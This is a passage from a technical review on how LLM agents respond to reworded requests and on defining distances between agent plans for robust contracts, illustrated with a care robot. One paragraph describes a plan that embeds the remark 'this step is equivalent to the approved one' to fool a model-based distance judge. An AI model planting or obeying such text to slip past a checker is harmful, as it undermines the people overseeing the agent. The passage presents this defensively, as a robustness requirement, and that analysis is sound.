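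This is still weak evidence about plans. The similarity scores cover the agent's thoughts but not its tool calls, and an agent that reads "see" instead of "visit" will use different words when it reasons. In this model the final answers hardly differed between the two kinds of edit, so much of the drift may have been harmless.

### Missing, irrelevant and wrong information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, where agents work across ordinary software applications. In each test they altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. Each alteration removed needed information, added irrelevant information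 or introduced an error, giving twelve combinations per task.

Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The drop varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its original score, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

Most of these edits change more than the wording. A separate LLM checked that each edit kept the goal and left some way to reach it, but an order that no longer names the rooms is missing information, and the robot should ask for it. Removing information from the user's request lowered scores on Toolathlon by far the most. The drops in score therefore measure how well agents cope with imperfect information, and they overstate the effect of wording alone.

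For the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while the larger edits of removing a whole tool and adding a fake one lowered it by 5.3 and 4.3 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a false description causes no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. There were only about 20 edits of each type, on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

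They also read 30 traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit, although it had solved the original task. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. The most common first mistake, in 13 traces, was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it into the result.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The formula was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars, where 17.1 and 4.5 are the price multiples of the buyer and the target. Xu and colleagues deleted 17.1 from the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the 466, calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097, without looking for the missing number or asking for it. An operator who relies on an assume-guarantee contract would want to know when the assumption has failed,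 and these traces suggest that the agent often won't tell them.

Each version ran only once. Chance probably doesn't explain the overall result, since all ten models did worse on both benchmarks. Chance is a bigger problem for the 30 traces, because Xu and colleagues selected pairs in which the first run succeeded and the second failed. If an agent solves a task half the time, a quarter of pairs of identical runs will fit that pattern. The deleted multiple plainly caused its failure, but some of the other failures might have happened anyway.

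### Comparing the actions themselves

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) compares the decisions of LLM agents in a social-deduction game, in which players with hidden roles judge one another's claims, vote and take secret actions at night. The researchers replayed games with one player's messages rewritten in simpler, richer or more polite language. Human annotators who did not know which version they were reading validated the rewriting. The study also includes the missing baseline, repeated samples without the change, which showed how much decisions varied by chance.

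No effect on votes or night actions remained after correction for multiple comparisons, which accounts for some tests looking positive by chance. So tone alone does not necessarily change what agents do. But the messages came from another player whose claims the agents had reason to distrust, whereas the care robot is supposed to follow the caregiver's words.

A robust agent must still react when the meaning changes. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), changing one word of a request, from "write" a function to "discuss" it, could switch the model's response from a tool call to plain text. That switch is sensible, but a test that treats every changed action as a fault would penalize the model for it.

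Testers also have to decide which part of the behaviour to compare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the outcome from the types of action and their order, and notes that varied routes to the same outcome can be useful. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), ReliabilityBench compares the agent's final state. This comparison would rightly ignore the order in which the robot visits the rooms. It would also miss a visit at 13:35, during rest hours, because the robot has checked all three residents by 15:00 either way and only the trace shows when it entered the room. Abichandani and colleagues designed their step-by-step measure, Recursive Semantic Divergence, for identical starting states, not reworded requests.

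### Averages and guarantees

All these experiments estimate rates from samples of rewordings, while a certificate covers every text within its radius. Suppose the care home draws 1,000 paraphrases at random from some source and all of them lead to acceptable plans. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of paraphrases from that source would fail. That bound doesn't apply to a new caregiver who phrases orders differently, or to someone who searches for a wording that fails.

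To refute a certificate, someone would need a text inside its radius for which the true majority label is different. High failure rates in these studies would not be enough, because none of them tested a smoothed system. Zhang and Guo's paraphrases also had an average edit distance of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of them would lie far outside a radius of two or three tokens.

The evidence therefore supports one practical premise of Bensalem and colleagues' argument, that harmless rewordings that current certificates do not cover can change a model's output. There is much less evidence on whether they change an agent's actions, and none on how often they break a contract, because no experiment checked behaviour against one.

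## What must a distance between behaviours measure for a specification to be robust?

Engineers can already measure how close a physical system comes to breaking its specification, which a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" does not show. Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that a rule such as x ≤ c gives the same verdict for a value just above c as for one far above it. Likewise, a deadline gives the same verdict for an event that comes a moment late as for one that never comes.

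### Margins for physical signals

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". A little random noise makes one of them break the rule, because it only just obeyed it. To put a number on this, they take the distance d between two signals to be the largest gap between them at any moment. The robustness margin of a signal x that satisfies a specification is its distance to the nearest signal that violates it:

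ρ(x) = inf { d(x, y) : y violates the specification }

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which covers cases where violating signals come ever closer to some distance without reaching it.

Suppose the care robot must never exceed 0.8 metres per second in a dim corridor, and its highest speed on one run is 0.6. Any run that breaks the limit must exceed 0.8 at a moment when this run was at 0.6 or less, so the two differ by more than 0.2. A run that is identical except that it briefly reaches 0.801 where this one reached 0.6 differs by only 0.201. The margin is therefore 0.2 metres per second.

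If d(x, y) < ρ(x), then y also satisfies the specification, because ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest violating run. If bumps and gusts change the robot's speed by at most 0.15, this one run is enough to show that all the disturbed runs stay within the limit.

The set of violating signals is usually too complicated to write down, so Fainekos and Pappas compute an estimate from the formula. For a basic statement such as "the speed is at most 0.8", the estimate is the distance between the speed and 0.8, made negative if the statement is false. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. They prove that the estimate for a satisfied specification never exceeds the true margin, and that it is exact when the specification uses only "and" and "always", as the speed limit does.

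The estimate can be too low when a rule contains "or". For example, a signal might stay at 0 under a rule that it must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each range allows a deviation of 1, so the estimate is 1, even though the signal could move almost to −2 or 2 without breaking the rule. This error doesn't compromise safety, since it only makes the engineer more cautious.

#### Margins in time

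The largest gap between two behaviours at any moment is a poor measure of how close a run comes to missing a deadline. Suppose a resident's glass must contain more than 200 ml at some moment between 14:00 and 15:00. The robot puts down a glass containing 250 ml at 14:05 on one run and at 14:59 on another. The margin is 50 ml in both cases, but a two-minute delay would break the rule only on the second run. Donzé and Maler therefore add a margin in time, which is how far events can shift before the verdict changes. If the glass stays full, the first delivery could come up to 55 minutes later and still meet the rule, but the second could come only one minute later.

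In *A Robust Interpretation of Duration Calculus*, Fränzle and Hansen (2004) get a margin by changing the specification instead of the behaviour. The margin is how far a formula's constants can change without changing its verdict. If rest hours end at 14:00, the deadline is 15:00, and the robot enters the first room at 14:05 and finishes at 14:50, the margin is five minutes, because the verdict would change if rest hours ended any later than 14:05. But "bring water if needed" contains no number to change. This illustrates the difficulty for LLM agents, since all these margins rely on quantities that already have a natural distance.

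### The robust contract

Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a violation of the assumption, up to some tolerance, weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. This can be made precise as follows. Let A be the set of requests and environments that satisfy the assumption, and G the set of behaviours that satisfy the guarantee. The contract is robust up to a tolerance ε₀ if, for every ε ≤ ε₀ and every request or environment e,

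if e is at most ε away from A, then the agent's behaviour in e is at most κ(ε) away from G.

The function κ bounds how far the agent may fall short of the guarantee when the assumption is violated by an amount ε. Since κ(0) = 0, the agent must meet the guarantee in full whenever the assumption holds, as in an ordinary contract. "At most in proportion" means that κ(ε) = Kε for some constant K.

The usual way to prove such a contract is to bound how much the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a change of size ε in the request or environment moves the behaviour by at most κ(ε). If the original behaviour was in G, the new one is at most κ(ε) away from G. If the original also had a margin greater than κ(ε), the new behaviour still satisfies the guarantee in full.

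Suppose the robot's speed contract sets a limit of 0.8 metres per second and assumes a level floor, and each degree of slope adds at most 0.05 metres per second to the robot's speed. If the robot plans to drive at 0.6, it reaches at most 0.7 on a slope of two degrees and stays within the limit. On a slope of six degrees it may reach 0.9 and break the limit, but the operator knows in advance that the excess will be at most 0.1.

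Two recent works on control use the same reasoning. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives a lower bound on a behaviour's margin when its deviation from a planned behaviour stays within a known set. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a signal's margin, as computed from the formula, changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal (Lipschitz continuity), provided that the quantities in the formula's basic statements are also Lipschitz continuous.

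A robust contract on the care robot's plan would need three things:

- a distance on requests or environments, to measure how badly the assumption fails
- a distance on behaviours, to measure how far a plan is from satisfying the guarantee
- a bound κ that connects the two

A token-level certificate supplies none of these for plans. Its distance between texts counts edits, which does not measure how badly an assumption about meaning fails. It compares outputs only by their labels, so its bound does not cover the plan. Beyond the certified radius, the bound does not cover the label either.

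The guarantee also depends on the request. If the caregiver writes "19" instead of "18", a plan that still goes to Room 18 hasn't changed, but it no longer satisfies the guarantee. The distance must therefore measure how far a plan is from the plans that the request calls for.

### Requirements for the distance

The distance on behaviours, d, is the hardest of the three to supply. Its requirements follow from how a robust contract uses it.

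#### Equivalent plans are at distance zero

"Check hydration and wellbeing" and "check wellbeing and hydration" mean the same, so their distance should be zero. But one wording may lead the robot to ask about thirst first, and the other about mood. Because κ(0) = 0, the bound requires the two resulting plans to be at distance zero as well. If their distance under d is 0.1, the agent breaks the bound although no resident is worse off.

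#### Violations are further away than harmless changes

The proof about margins covers other plans only if the margin is positive. A plan to enter Room 12 at exactly 14:00 has no margin when the rest hours end at 14:00. This is a fault in the plan, and starting at 14:05 would fix it. But if d were zero between a plan with water and the same plan without it, every plan would have a margin of zero under the rule about water, and replanning could not make it positive.

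A positive margin is of little use if harmless changes can exceed it. If d counts changed entries in the written plan, the early visit at 13:05 limits the margin to 1, but κ must be at least 8 to allow for visiting the rooms in reverse order.

#### Small changes add up to no more than their sum

A rewording may make the robot start two minutes earlier, and a fast clock may make it start another two minutes earlier. If the plan had a margin of five minutes and the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the operator can conclude that at least one minute is left. To see why, let x have margin ρ and let y be δ away from x. Then every violating plan z satisfies ρ ≤ d(x, z) ≤ δ + d(y, z), so z is at least ρ − δ away from y.

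Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, recall that calling two random processes close when their probabilities are close does not give a transitive relation. Process P can be close to Q, and Q to R, without P being close to R. Earlier researchers therefore concluded that closeness should be a metric.

The distance need not be symmetric, because the proofs here only measure from the original behaviour to the new one. The distance from a good plan to one that forgets the water can therefore be large even if the distance from the plan without water to the one with it is small.

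#### The distance reflects consequences

A promise that the guarantee weakens by at most 0.1 is useful only if a weakening of 0.1 cannot allow a disaster. Let h(y) be the harm done by behaviour y, with h(y) = 0 for y in G. The distance must then satisfy h(y) ≤ H · d(y, G) for some constant H that the operator can accept.

Suppose the resident of Room 15 must not drink before an operation. One faulty plan puts her neighbour's glass on the wrong table, and another gives her a glass of water to drink. Each fault may be a single wrong argument in the text of the plan. The robot can later move the glass to the right table, but it cannot undo her drinking the water. A distance based only on the state of the objects at 15:00 could fail to distinguish the two faults, because both glasses may be empty and back in the kitchen by then.

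Distances that give later steps less weight are also risky. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a mistake at the fourteenth step counts for only a quarter as much as the same mistake at the first. But giving a drink to a resident who must not have one is equally serious whether her room comes first or last.

#### The distance depends on the state of the world

The distance between two plans depends on a state s of the world that the planner may not know yet. "Bring water if needed" and "bring water to everyone" lead to the same three deliveries if all three residents are thirsty, but if none is, the second plan makes three unnecessary ones. In another case, from Bensalem and colleagues, a clinical procedure makes Room 15 off limits. The plan was acceptable when the planner wrote it, and only current information about the room shows that the robot must skip the visit there.

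One solution is to take the largest distance over all states that the assumption allows. This keeps the triangle inequality, and a bound on the largest distance also bounds the distance in each of those states. But the largest distance can overstate how far apart two plans are in a particular state. The two water plans would count as three deliveries apart even on a hot afternoon when everyone is thirsty.

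#### The distance extends to random behaviour

An LLM planner produces a range of plans with different probabilities, so a contract needs a distance between probability distributions. The Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, builds one from d. Let P be the distribution of plans under the original wording and Q the distribution under a new one. A coupling is a way of pairing them up: a joint distribution of two plans X and Y in which X follows P and Y follows Q. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance that any coupling achieves:

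W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)]

van Breugel (2016), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, uses this minimum to compare the possible next states of two random processes.

Now suppose that every plan from P satisfies the specification with a margin of at least ρ, and that W(P, Q) = w. Then the probability that a plan from Q violates the specification is at most w/ρ:

1. Take a coupling whose average distance is w.
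2. Whenever Y violates the specification, d(X, Y) is at least ρ, because X has a margin of at least ρ.
3. The average distance is therefore at least ρ times the probability that Y violates it.
4. So w ≥ ρ · Pr(Y violates), and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

If no coupling reaches the minimum exactly, couplings that come arbitrarily close to it give the same result. With w = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, at most 4% of plans under the new wording violate the specification. No better bound is possible without further information, because this one can be reached. If the original wording always produces the same plan, and the new wording replaces it in 4% of runs with a violating plan at distance 0.5, then w is exactly 0.02.

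Real planners will not always have a margin of ρ. If a share δ of the original plans has a smaller margin or none, the bound becomes δ + w/ρ, since a violation under the new wording must either be paired with one of those plans or lie at least ρ away from its partner. For δ = 5%, this gives 9%, so a contract that holds with probability 0.95 would weaken to 0.91, provided that the original 95% satisfy the guarantee with a margin of at least 0.5.

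A robust contract needs this kind of gradual weakening, but w is an average, so it can be small even when a rare departure is very large. The bound limits how often the robot breaks the contract, but not how severe each breach is.

#### Runs provide an estimate

An operator cannot calculate w for an LLM, so must estimate it from test runs. The operator runs the agent many times on both wordings, pairs the runs, and averages the distances between paired runs. Any coupling has an average distance of at least w, so the true average for this pairing is an upper bound on w. If the distances lie between 0 and 1 and the pairs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits how far the measured average can be below the true one. For 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence, that limit is 0.039. A measured average of 0.02 then shows only that w is at most 0.059, and the bound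 on violations rises from 4% to about 12%. With 10,000 pairs, the bound on violations is about 6%.

Random pairing can also overstate w. Suppose d counts a different order of rooms as 1, and a robot chooses the ascending order in 80% of runs, whatever the wording. The measured average is then about 0.32, although w is zero. If the operator controls the model, running both wordings with the same random numbers may reduce this error.

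The method treats a whole run as one observation because the steps within a run depend on one another. Bensalem and colleagues regard this dependence as one reason standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to agents. They note that nobody has extended the existing methods for dependent data to runs of varying length across several contract layers. Updating the model also requires collecting new runs.

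The tester also needs the margin ρ, the distance to the nearest violation, which cannot be determined from sampled plans alone. As with physical signals, a lower bound on ρ is enough. Estimation errors are safe if they make w too high or ρ too low.

#### A learned distance resists manipulation

If a language model or an embedding supplies the distance, its errors matter most where someone can exploit them. A plan could send the robot into a resting resident's room and include the remark "this step is equivalent to the approved one". A model that reads the plan may then assign it a small distance. Even if nobody tries to exploit the errors, a system that picks the plan with the smallest measured distance to an approved one will tend to pick plans whose measured distance is too small.

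A low average error is therefore not enough. Let d be the true distance and d̂ the learned one. Robustness requires a bound η such that d̂(x, y) ≥ d(x, y) − η for every plan y that the agent or an attacker could produce. If x has a margin of 0.5 and η is 0.1, every plan with a measured distance below 0.4 is safe. With the same margin, if η is 0.5 or more, no measured distance is small enough to guarantee safety.

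### Why no distance suits every specification

Whether the order of the rooms matters depends on the rule. For the contract about water and rest hours, "12, 15, 18" and "18, 15, 12" are equivalent if all visits take place between 14:00 and 15:00, so their distance should be zero. If the resident of Room 12 catches a stomach virus, the home may require the robot to visit that room last. Then "18, 15, 12" satisfies the hygiene rule and "12, 15, 18" violates it, so neither plan has any margin if the distance between them is still zero.

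Whenever a specification accepts x and rejects y, d(x, y) must be greater than zero. A distance for all possible specifications could therefore not treat any two different plans as equivalent, even if they differ only in whether the robot says "good afternoon" or "hello". Which plans count as equivalent depends on the specifications that someone wants to check.

Fahrenberg, Legay and Thrane (2011), in *The Quantitative Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectrum*, accept this and let engineers supply the distance between traces, from which their theory derives distances between whole systems. The choice matters even for simple delays. Suppose the robot is four minutes late for each of three visits on one day and twelve minutes late for a single visit on another. The days score 4 and 12 if the distance from the schedule is the largest delay, but both score 12 if it is the sum of the delays. A rule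 about how long any resident may wait needs the largest delay, while a rule about overtime needs the sum.

Their general definition also sets the distance between traces of different lengths to infinity. A robot that sends one extra progress report would then be infinitely far from the original plan, which is reasonable for some machines but not for this one. Fahrenberg and Legay, in *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems*, also say that a number of applications need distances not based on the largest difference at any step.

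### Building a distance from specifications

If the specifications determine what a distance must separate, they can also define it. For this they need to be quantitative, so that each formula f gives a behaviour a value between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The distance between two behaviours is then the largest difference in value that any formula in a chosen set F assigns to them:

d(x, y) = sup { |f(x) − f(y)| : f in F }

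Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is simply the maximum when there are finitely many formulas.

For the care robot, suppose all three residents need water and F contains three formulas, which measure the share of residents who get water, the share of rooms visited before 15:00, and the share of visits outside rest hours.

| Plan | Water | On time | Outside rest hours | Distance from original |
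|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, starting at 14:05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rooms in reverse order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First visit at 13:05 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike a count of changed entries, this distance is 0 for the reversed order and above 0 for the early visit. If the home adds a formula that is 1 when Room 12 comes last and 0 otherwise, the distance to the reversed order rises from 0 to 1. The home can also adjust the values to reflect consequences, for example by making a visit in rest hours lower the value by more than a third.

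The definition satisfies the triangle inequality because each formula's difference does. It also gives margins without a search for the nearest violation. If a plan scores 0.9 on a formula and the contract requires at least 0.8, every plan less than 0.1 away still meets the requirement. It is also the smallest distance that bounds the change in every formula's value between two plans, so differences that change no formula's value do not increase it.

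Desharnais and colleagues introduced this idea for processes that take labelled steps with certain probabilities. Earlier theory compared such processes by bisimilarity, which requires them to match step by step with exactly equal probabilities, so the slightest change in a probability made two processes different. Their formulas start from the constant 1 and can take the smaller of two values, cut a value off at a threshold, or multiply the probability of a step by the value of what follows. They prove that the resulting distance is zero exactly when two processes are bisimilar.

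They also prove that running each of two processes alongside the same third process does not increase the distance between them. This is valuable for contracts because replacing one component with a similar one cannot change the whole system by more than the two components differ.

Each step also carries a discount factor c, between 0 and 1. For example, one robot might always complete its next task, while another completes it 99% of the time and stops for good when it fails. The formula for "completes n more tasks" gives 1 for the first robot and 0.99ⁿ for the second. Without a discount (c = 1), the difference approaches 1 as n grows, so the robots are as far apart as possible. With c = 0.9, the difference is 0.9ⁿ(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which never exceeds 0.034. Desharnais and colleagues say that the exact numbers matter less than which processes approach each other. The numbers matter more for a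 robust contract, because they are compared with a margin.

The same approach works for richer logics. In *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2009) let basic statements take values in any metric space and fully characterise their distances using quantitative versions of two standard temporal logics. *Modal Characterisations of Behavioural Pseudometrics* (2015) also defines a distance as the largest difference over all formulas, and shows that it equals a distance defined step by step.

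Given these results, graded formulas for an LLM agent are enough to define a distance between its behaviours. Writing them is ordinary engineering for rooms, times and deliveries. It is harder for "check each resident's wellbeing", because someone has to decide how well a short chat at the door fulfils that instruction. If a language model decides, the distance is partly learned and can be manipulated. The formulas also do not supply the bound κ, which depends on how the planner responds to different wordings.

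### What happens with a distance of 0 or 1

The formulas need graded values. If each one returns only 0 or 1, the largest difference between two plans is also 0 or 1, and the contract becomes brittle again.

Suppose every plan that breaks the guarantee is at distance 1 from it. If κ(ε) is less than 1, the agent must meet the guarantee in full despite a violation of size ε; otherwise, any plan is allowed. With κ(ε) = 0.2ε, the agent must meet the full guarantee for violations smaller than 5, but may follow any plan once the violation reaches 5.

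If the distance on requests is also 0 or 1, every violation of the assumption has size 1. Either the guarantee must hold for every request, which makes the assumption pointless, or it no longer applies once the caregiver says "look in on" instead of "visit". An ordinary contract works in the second way. Fahrenberg and colleagues describe the same effect for their system distances. When any difference between traces counts as infinite, their theory reduces to ordinary yes-or-no verification, "in which everything is fragile".

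Randomness helps a little, because the bound on violations can then rise gradually. If any two different plans are at distance 1, the Kantorovich distance w is the smallest probability that plans differ when runs from before and after the change are paired. Every good plan has a margin of 1, so the share of violations is at most w. But harmless changes add as much to w as harmful ones. If a new wording lowers the share of runs in ascending order from 80% to 60%, and the other runs use the reverse order, then w is 0.2. The bound allows up to 20% violations, although both orders are fine.

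Setting the distance to 0 whenever two plans get the same verdict removes this problem but makes the bound circular. If all the original plans satisfy the contract, w equals the share of new plans that violate it, so the operator would have to know that share before applying the bound.

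## How well do existing distances between plans and agents meet those requirements?

Researchers already compare plans, runs and agents in many ways, mostly to grade agents, train them or generate varied plans. A distance that works well for those purposes can still be unsuitable as a margin for a contract.

### Counting edits to tool calls

An obvious approach is to treat each tool call as a letter and compare two traces like two spellings of a word. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this to measure how far an agent's trace is from a correct reference trace. Adding a call, deleting one or replacing it with a call to a different tool counts as 1. Calling the right tool with different arguments counts as 0.5. The distance is the smallest total that turns one trace into the other.

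In their example, the reference trace calls tool A with x = 1 and then tool B with y = 2. The agent calls A with x = 9, then an unrelated tool C, then B with y = 2. The wrong argument adds 0.5 to the distance and the extra call adds 1, for a total of 1.5.

This distance obeys the triangle inequality, but it does not reflect the harm done. Suppose an agent must look up an invoice and pay Alice. A trace that pays Bob instead is at distance 0.5 from the correct trace, while one that looks up the invoice twice before paying Alice is at distance 1. The correct trace therefore has a margin of at most 0.5 under the rule "pay only the supplier", and any bound loose enough to allow the second lookup also allows the wrong payment. In the care robot's plan, the visit at 13:05 adds only 0.5 to the distance, while reversing the order changes eight room numbers and adds 4.

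Increasing the weight for changing a recipient is not enough to fix this. If that weight is 10, deleting the payment to Alice and inserting one to Bob, at weight 1 each, still gives a distance of 2. The operator would also have to increase the weights for inserting and deleting payments, then do the same for every other tool and argument that matters, which amounts to writing a specification as a list of weights.

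The distance contributes only a quarter of the reward that Elkoussy and Perez use to train a model. Half comes from a compliance score, the weighted share of temporal-logic rules that a trace satisfies. This score is a graded formula, so it could define a distance in the way described earlier. But it would penalize an extra lookup more than a wrong recipient, because the lookup would break a rule about the number of calls, with a weight of 3, while the wrong recipient would break two rules with weights of 1.5 and 1. Elkoussy and Perez keep the weight for exact arguments low so that one arithmetic error does not eliminate the reward. That makes sense for training, but a contract about payments would need different weights.

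Dividing by length causes another problem. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, describe a common version that divides the number of edits by the length of the longer trace, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. This version can break the triangle inequality. Take three plans, with every edit costing 1:

- P: check Room 12, check Room 15
- Q: check Room 12, check Room 15, check Room 12
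- R: check Room 15, check Room 12

P and Q differ by one edit, and so do Q and R, so both distances are 1/3. P and R differ by two edits and each have length 2, so their distance is 1. This is more than the sum of the other two distances, 2/3, so an operator who subtracts those two from a margin would get the wrong answer.

### Measuring from the specification instead of a reference

Any distance to a single reference trace also penalises other correct ways of doing the task. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded how a person completes 794 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. They compared an agent that chooses one step at a time with one that plans the whole task in advance. The two had similar success rates, 38.4% and 36.3%, but the first matched 82% of the human steps and the second only 58%. Even on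 the tasks it completed, the second agent matched 63%. A successful run can therefore differ greatly from the reference, although an LLM decided which steps matched, so these figures include its errors.

Edit distance can avoid this if it measures how far a trace is from the specification. *Quantitative Monitoring of STL with Edit Distance* (Jakšić, Ničković and colleagues, 2016) does this for digitised signals and temporal-logic formulas. Its algorithm finds the smallest edit that makes a signal satisfy the formula. If the signal already satisfies it, the margin is the size of the smallest edit that would violate the formula. Edits can change values or shift them in time, so the distance covers both wrong values and late events.

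In the invoice example, this distance is zero for the trace with the second lookup, because that trace already obeys the payment rule, and positive for the trace with the wrong payment. It is therefore a better measure of how badly a trace breaks a contract.

It does not fix the margin, because the correct trace is still one changed argument away from a violation and the harmless lookup still moves that trace by one inserted call. The weight of a changed value is also harder to choose for tool calls than for signals. A speed of 0.6 is closer to 0.8 than to 2.0, but there is no such scale for the distance between Bob and Alice.

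### Distances from automated planning

Researchers in automated planning were comparing plans long before LLM agents existed. In *Plan Stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues count the actions that appear in only one of two plans to measure how much of an existing plan survives when circumstances force a change. In *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (2007), Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues look for plans that differ from one another, and compare them by their actions, causal links or the states they pass through.

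**Actions.** Suppose the care robot's plan is to visit each of the three rooms once. If the actions do not include times, reversing the order of the visits gives a distance of zero, as it should, but so does moving the first visit to 13:05, which breaks the rule about rest hours. If the actions include times, moving the first visit replaces one action and gives a distance of 2. Reversing the order replaces two actions and gives a distance of 4, so the harmless change scores as larger than the violation.

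Raj and colleagues describe a related distance that compares how often each action occurs in two traces. It also ignores order, so it gives zero when the robot visits Room 12 first instead of last, even if the hygiene rule requires Room 12 to be last. If it counts only the names of tools, it gives zero for a payment to Bob as well.

A **causal link** connects an action that makes a condition true with a later action that needs it. Fetching a glass of water makes "the robot is holding water" true, and handing the glass over requires that condition. A plan that leaves out the water loses the link. Reversing the order of the visits keeps every link if each visit begins and ends in the corridor, so the distance between the two plans is zero. A distance based on causal links is closer to what the contract needs than a count of actions.

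But causal links show how a plan achieves its goals, and they may not include a prohibition. The visit at 13:05 has the same links as the visit at 14:05, so a distance based on those links does not distinguish them unless the planning model lists "rest hours are over" as a condition for entering.

**States.** Comparing the states after each step takes the consequences of actions into account, so the distance can separate permanent errors from temporary ones. If the resident who must not drink before an operation drinks a glass of water halfway through a plan, the fact that she has drunk remains true in every later state and adds to the distance at every later step. A glass on the wrong table adds to the distance only until the robot moves it to the right one.

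Comparing states by position is an unreliable way to measure the distance between plans, because an error near the end affects few later states and so adds little to the distance. It is also sensitive to harmless extra steps, since one added lookup at the start shifts every later state by one place.

All the distances based on causal links and states require a formal model of each action's conditions and effects. Planning languages include such a model, but an LLM agent's tools often come with only a list of parameters and a description in ordinary English.

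### Swaps and repetitions that change nothing

A more exact approach starts by deciding which changes should cost nothing.

Two actions are independent in a given state if they can happen in either order and lead to the same result. Two plans are equivalent if a series of swaps between neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. Reading a calendar and reading an invoice are normally independent. Booking a hotel and booking a flight are independent if the account can cover both. If it can cover only one, the traveller gets whichever is booked first, so the order changes the result.

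Stutter equivalence ignores steps that leave the relevant facts unchanged. After each step of a trace, we record the facts that the specification mentions, then delete consecutive repetitions from the list. Two traces are stutter equivalent if their remaining lists are the same. For example, a second lookup of the same invoice disappears because it changes none of the facts in the payment rule, while a second sending of the same payment changes them and remains.

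The two ideas fit together. Suppose a lookup and a payment are independent, and only the payment changes a fact that the specification mentions. The specification can then distinguish only "unpaid" and "paid":

- Lookup first: unpaid, unpaid, paid
- Payment first: unpaid, paid, paid

Both lists reduce to "unpaid, paid", so the swap doesn't change any relevant fact. A temporal-logic formula that uses "always" and "eventually", but not "at the next step", is either true of both lists or false of both. If both actions change relevant facts, as two room visits do, the engineer must check that no rule depends on their order. The hygiene rule about Room 12 does depend on it, so it would fail this check.

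A robot that reads the schedule forever never delivers any water, so an endless repetition must not count as equivalent to a finite one, even though each reading looks harmless. A lookup also takes time, so if a deadline is close, the time is one of the relevant facts and the trace with the lookup is no longer equivalent to the trace without it.

These equivalences give only a yes or no, but they can be combined with edit costs. If permitted swaps and repetitions are free, the distance between two traces can be defined as the cost of the cheapest series of changes that turns one into the other. The triangle inequality then holds because a series from x to y followed by one from y to z is a series from x to z. With Elkoussy and Perez's costs for the remaining edits, the second invoice lookup now costs 0 and the payment to Bob still costs 0.5. The reversed room order costs 0 when no rule refers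 to it, and the early visit costs 0.5.

This combination meets the first three requirements for any rule whose relevant facts someone has listed, as long as every harmless change has an edit cost of 0. The edit costs still have to reflect consequences, and zero-cost edits make them harder to set. If adding a lookup has an edit cost of 0 and replacing a lookup with a payment has an edit cost of 1, then adding an unauthorised payment has a total edit cost of at most 1, because an agent's plan can be edited by adding a lookup and then replacing it with the payment. This limit holds even if the operator sets a higher edit cost for inserting payments directly.

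### Asking a model whether two actions mean the same

Listing the relevant facts is laborious, so many researchers let a model judge equivalence instead.

Comparing embeddings takes the least work because it avoids labelling each pair, but embeddings can place a harmless change further away than a changed payee, as the experiments with invoices showed. The usual cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, also breaks the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two shorter distances are 0.29 each and the longer one is 1. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids this problem.

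Comparing whole traces also requires deciding which actions to match. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, Li and Song (2026) give a general scheme for comparing sequences of reasoning steps, which sums the costs of the matched pairs and adds a penalty for gaps. They call the result a cost unless the chosen version satisfies the metric axioms.

An LLM can instead judge each pair directly. Shahnovsky and Dror prompt an LLM to output 1 if a human action and an agent's action express the same intent, and 0 otherwise. "Search for flights" and "find flights" should receive a 1, while actions with different dates should receive a 0. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues have the LLM choose one of three labels from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

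Abichandani and colleagues measured how GPT-4.1 applies these labels to tool calls:

| Pair of calls | Number of pairs | Equivalent | Neutral | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

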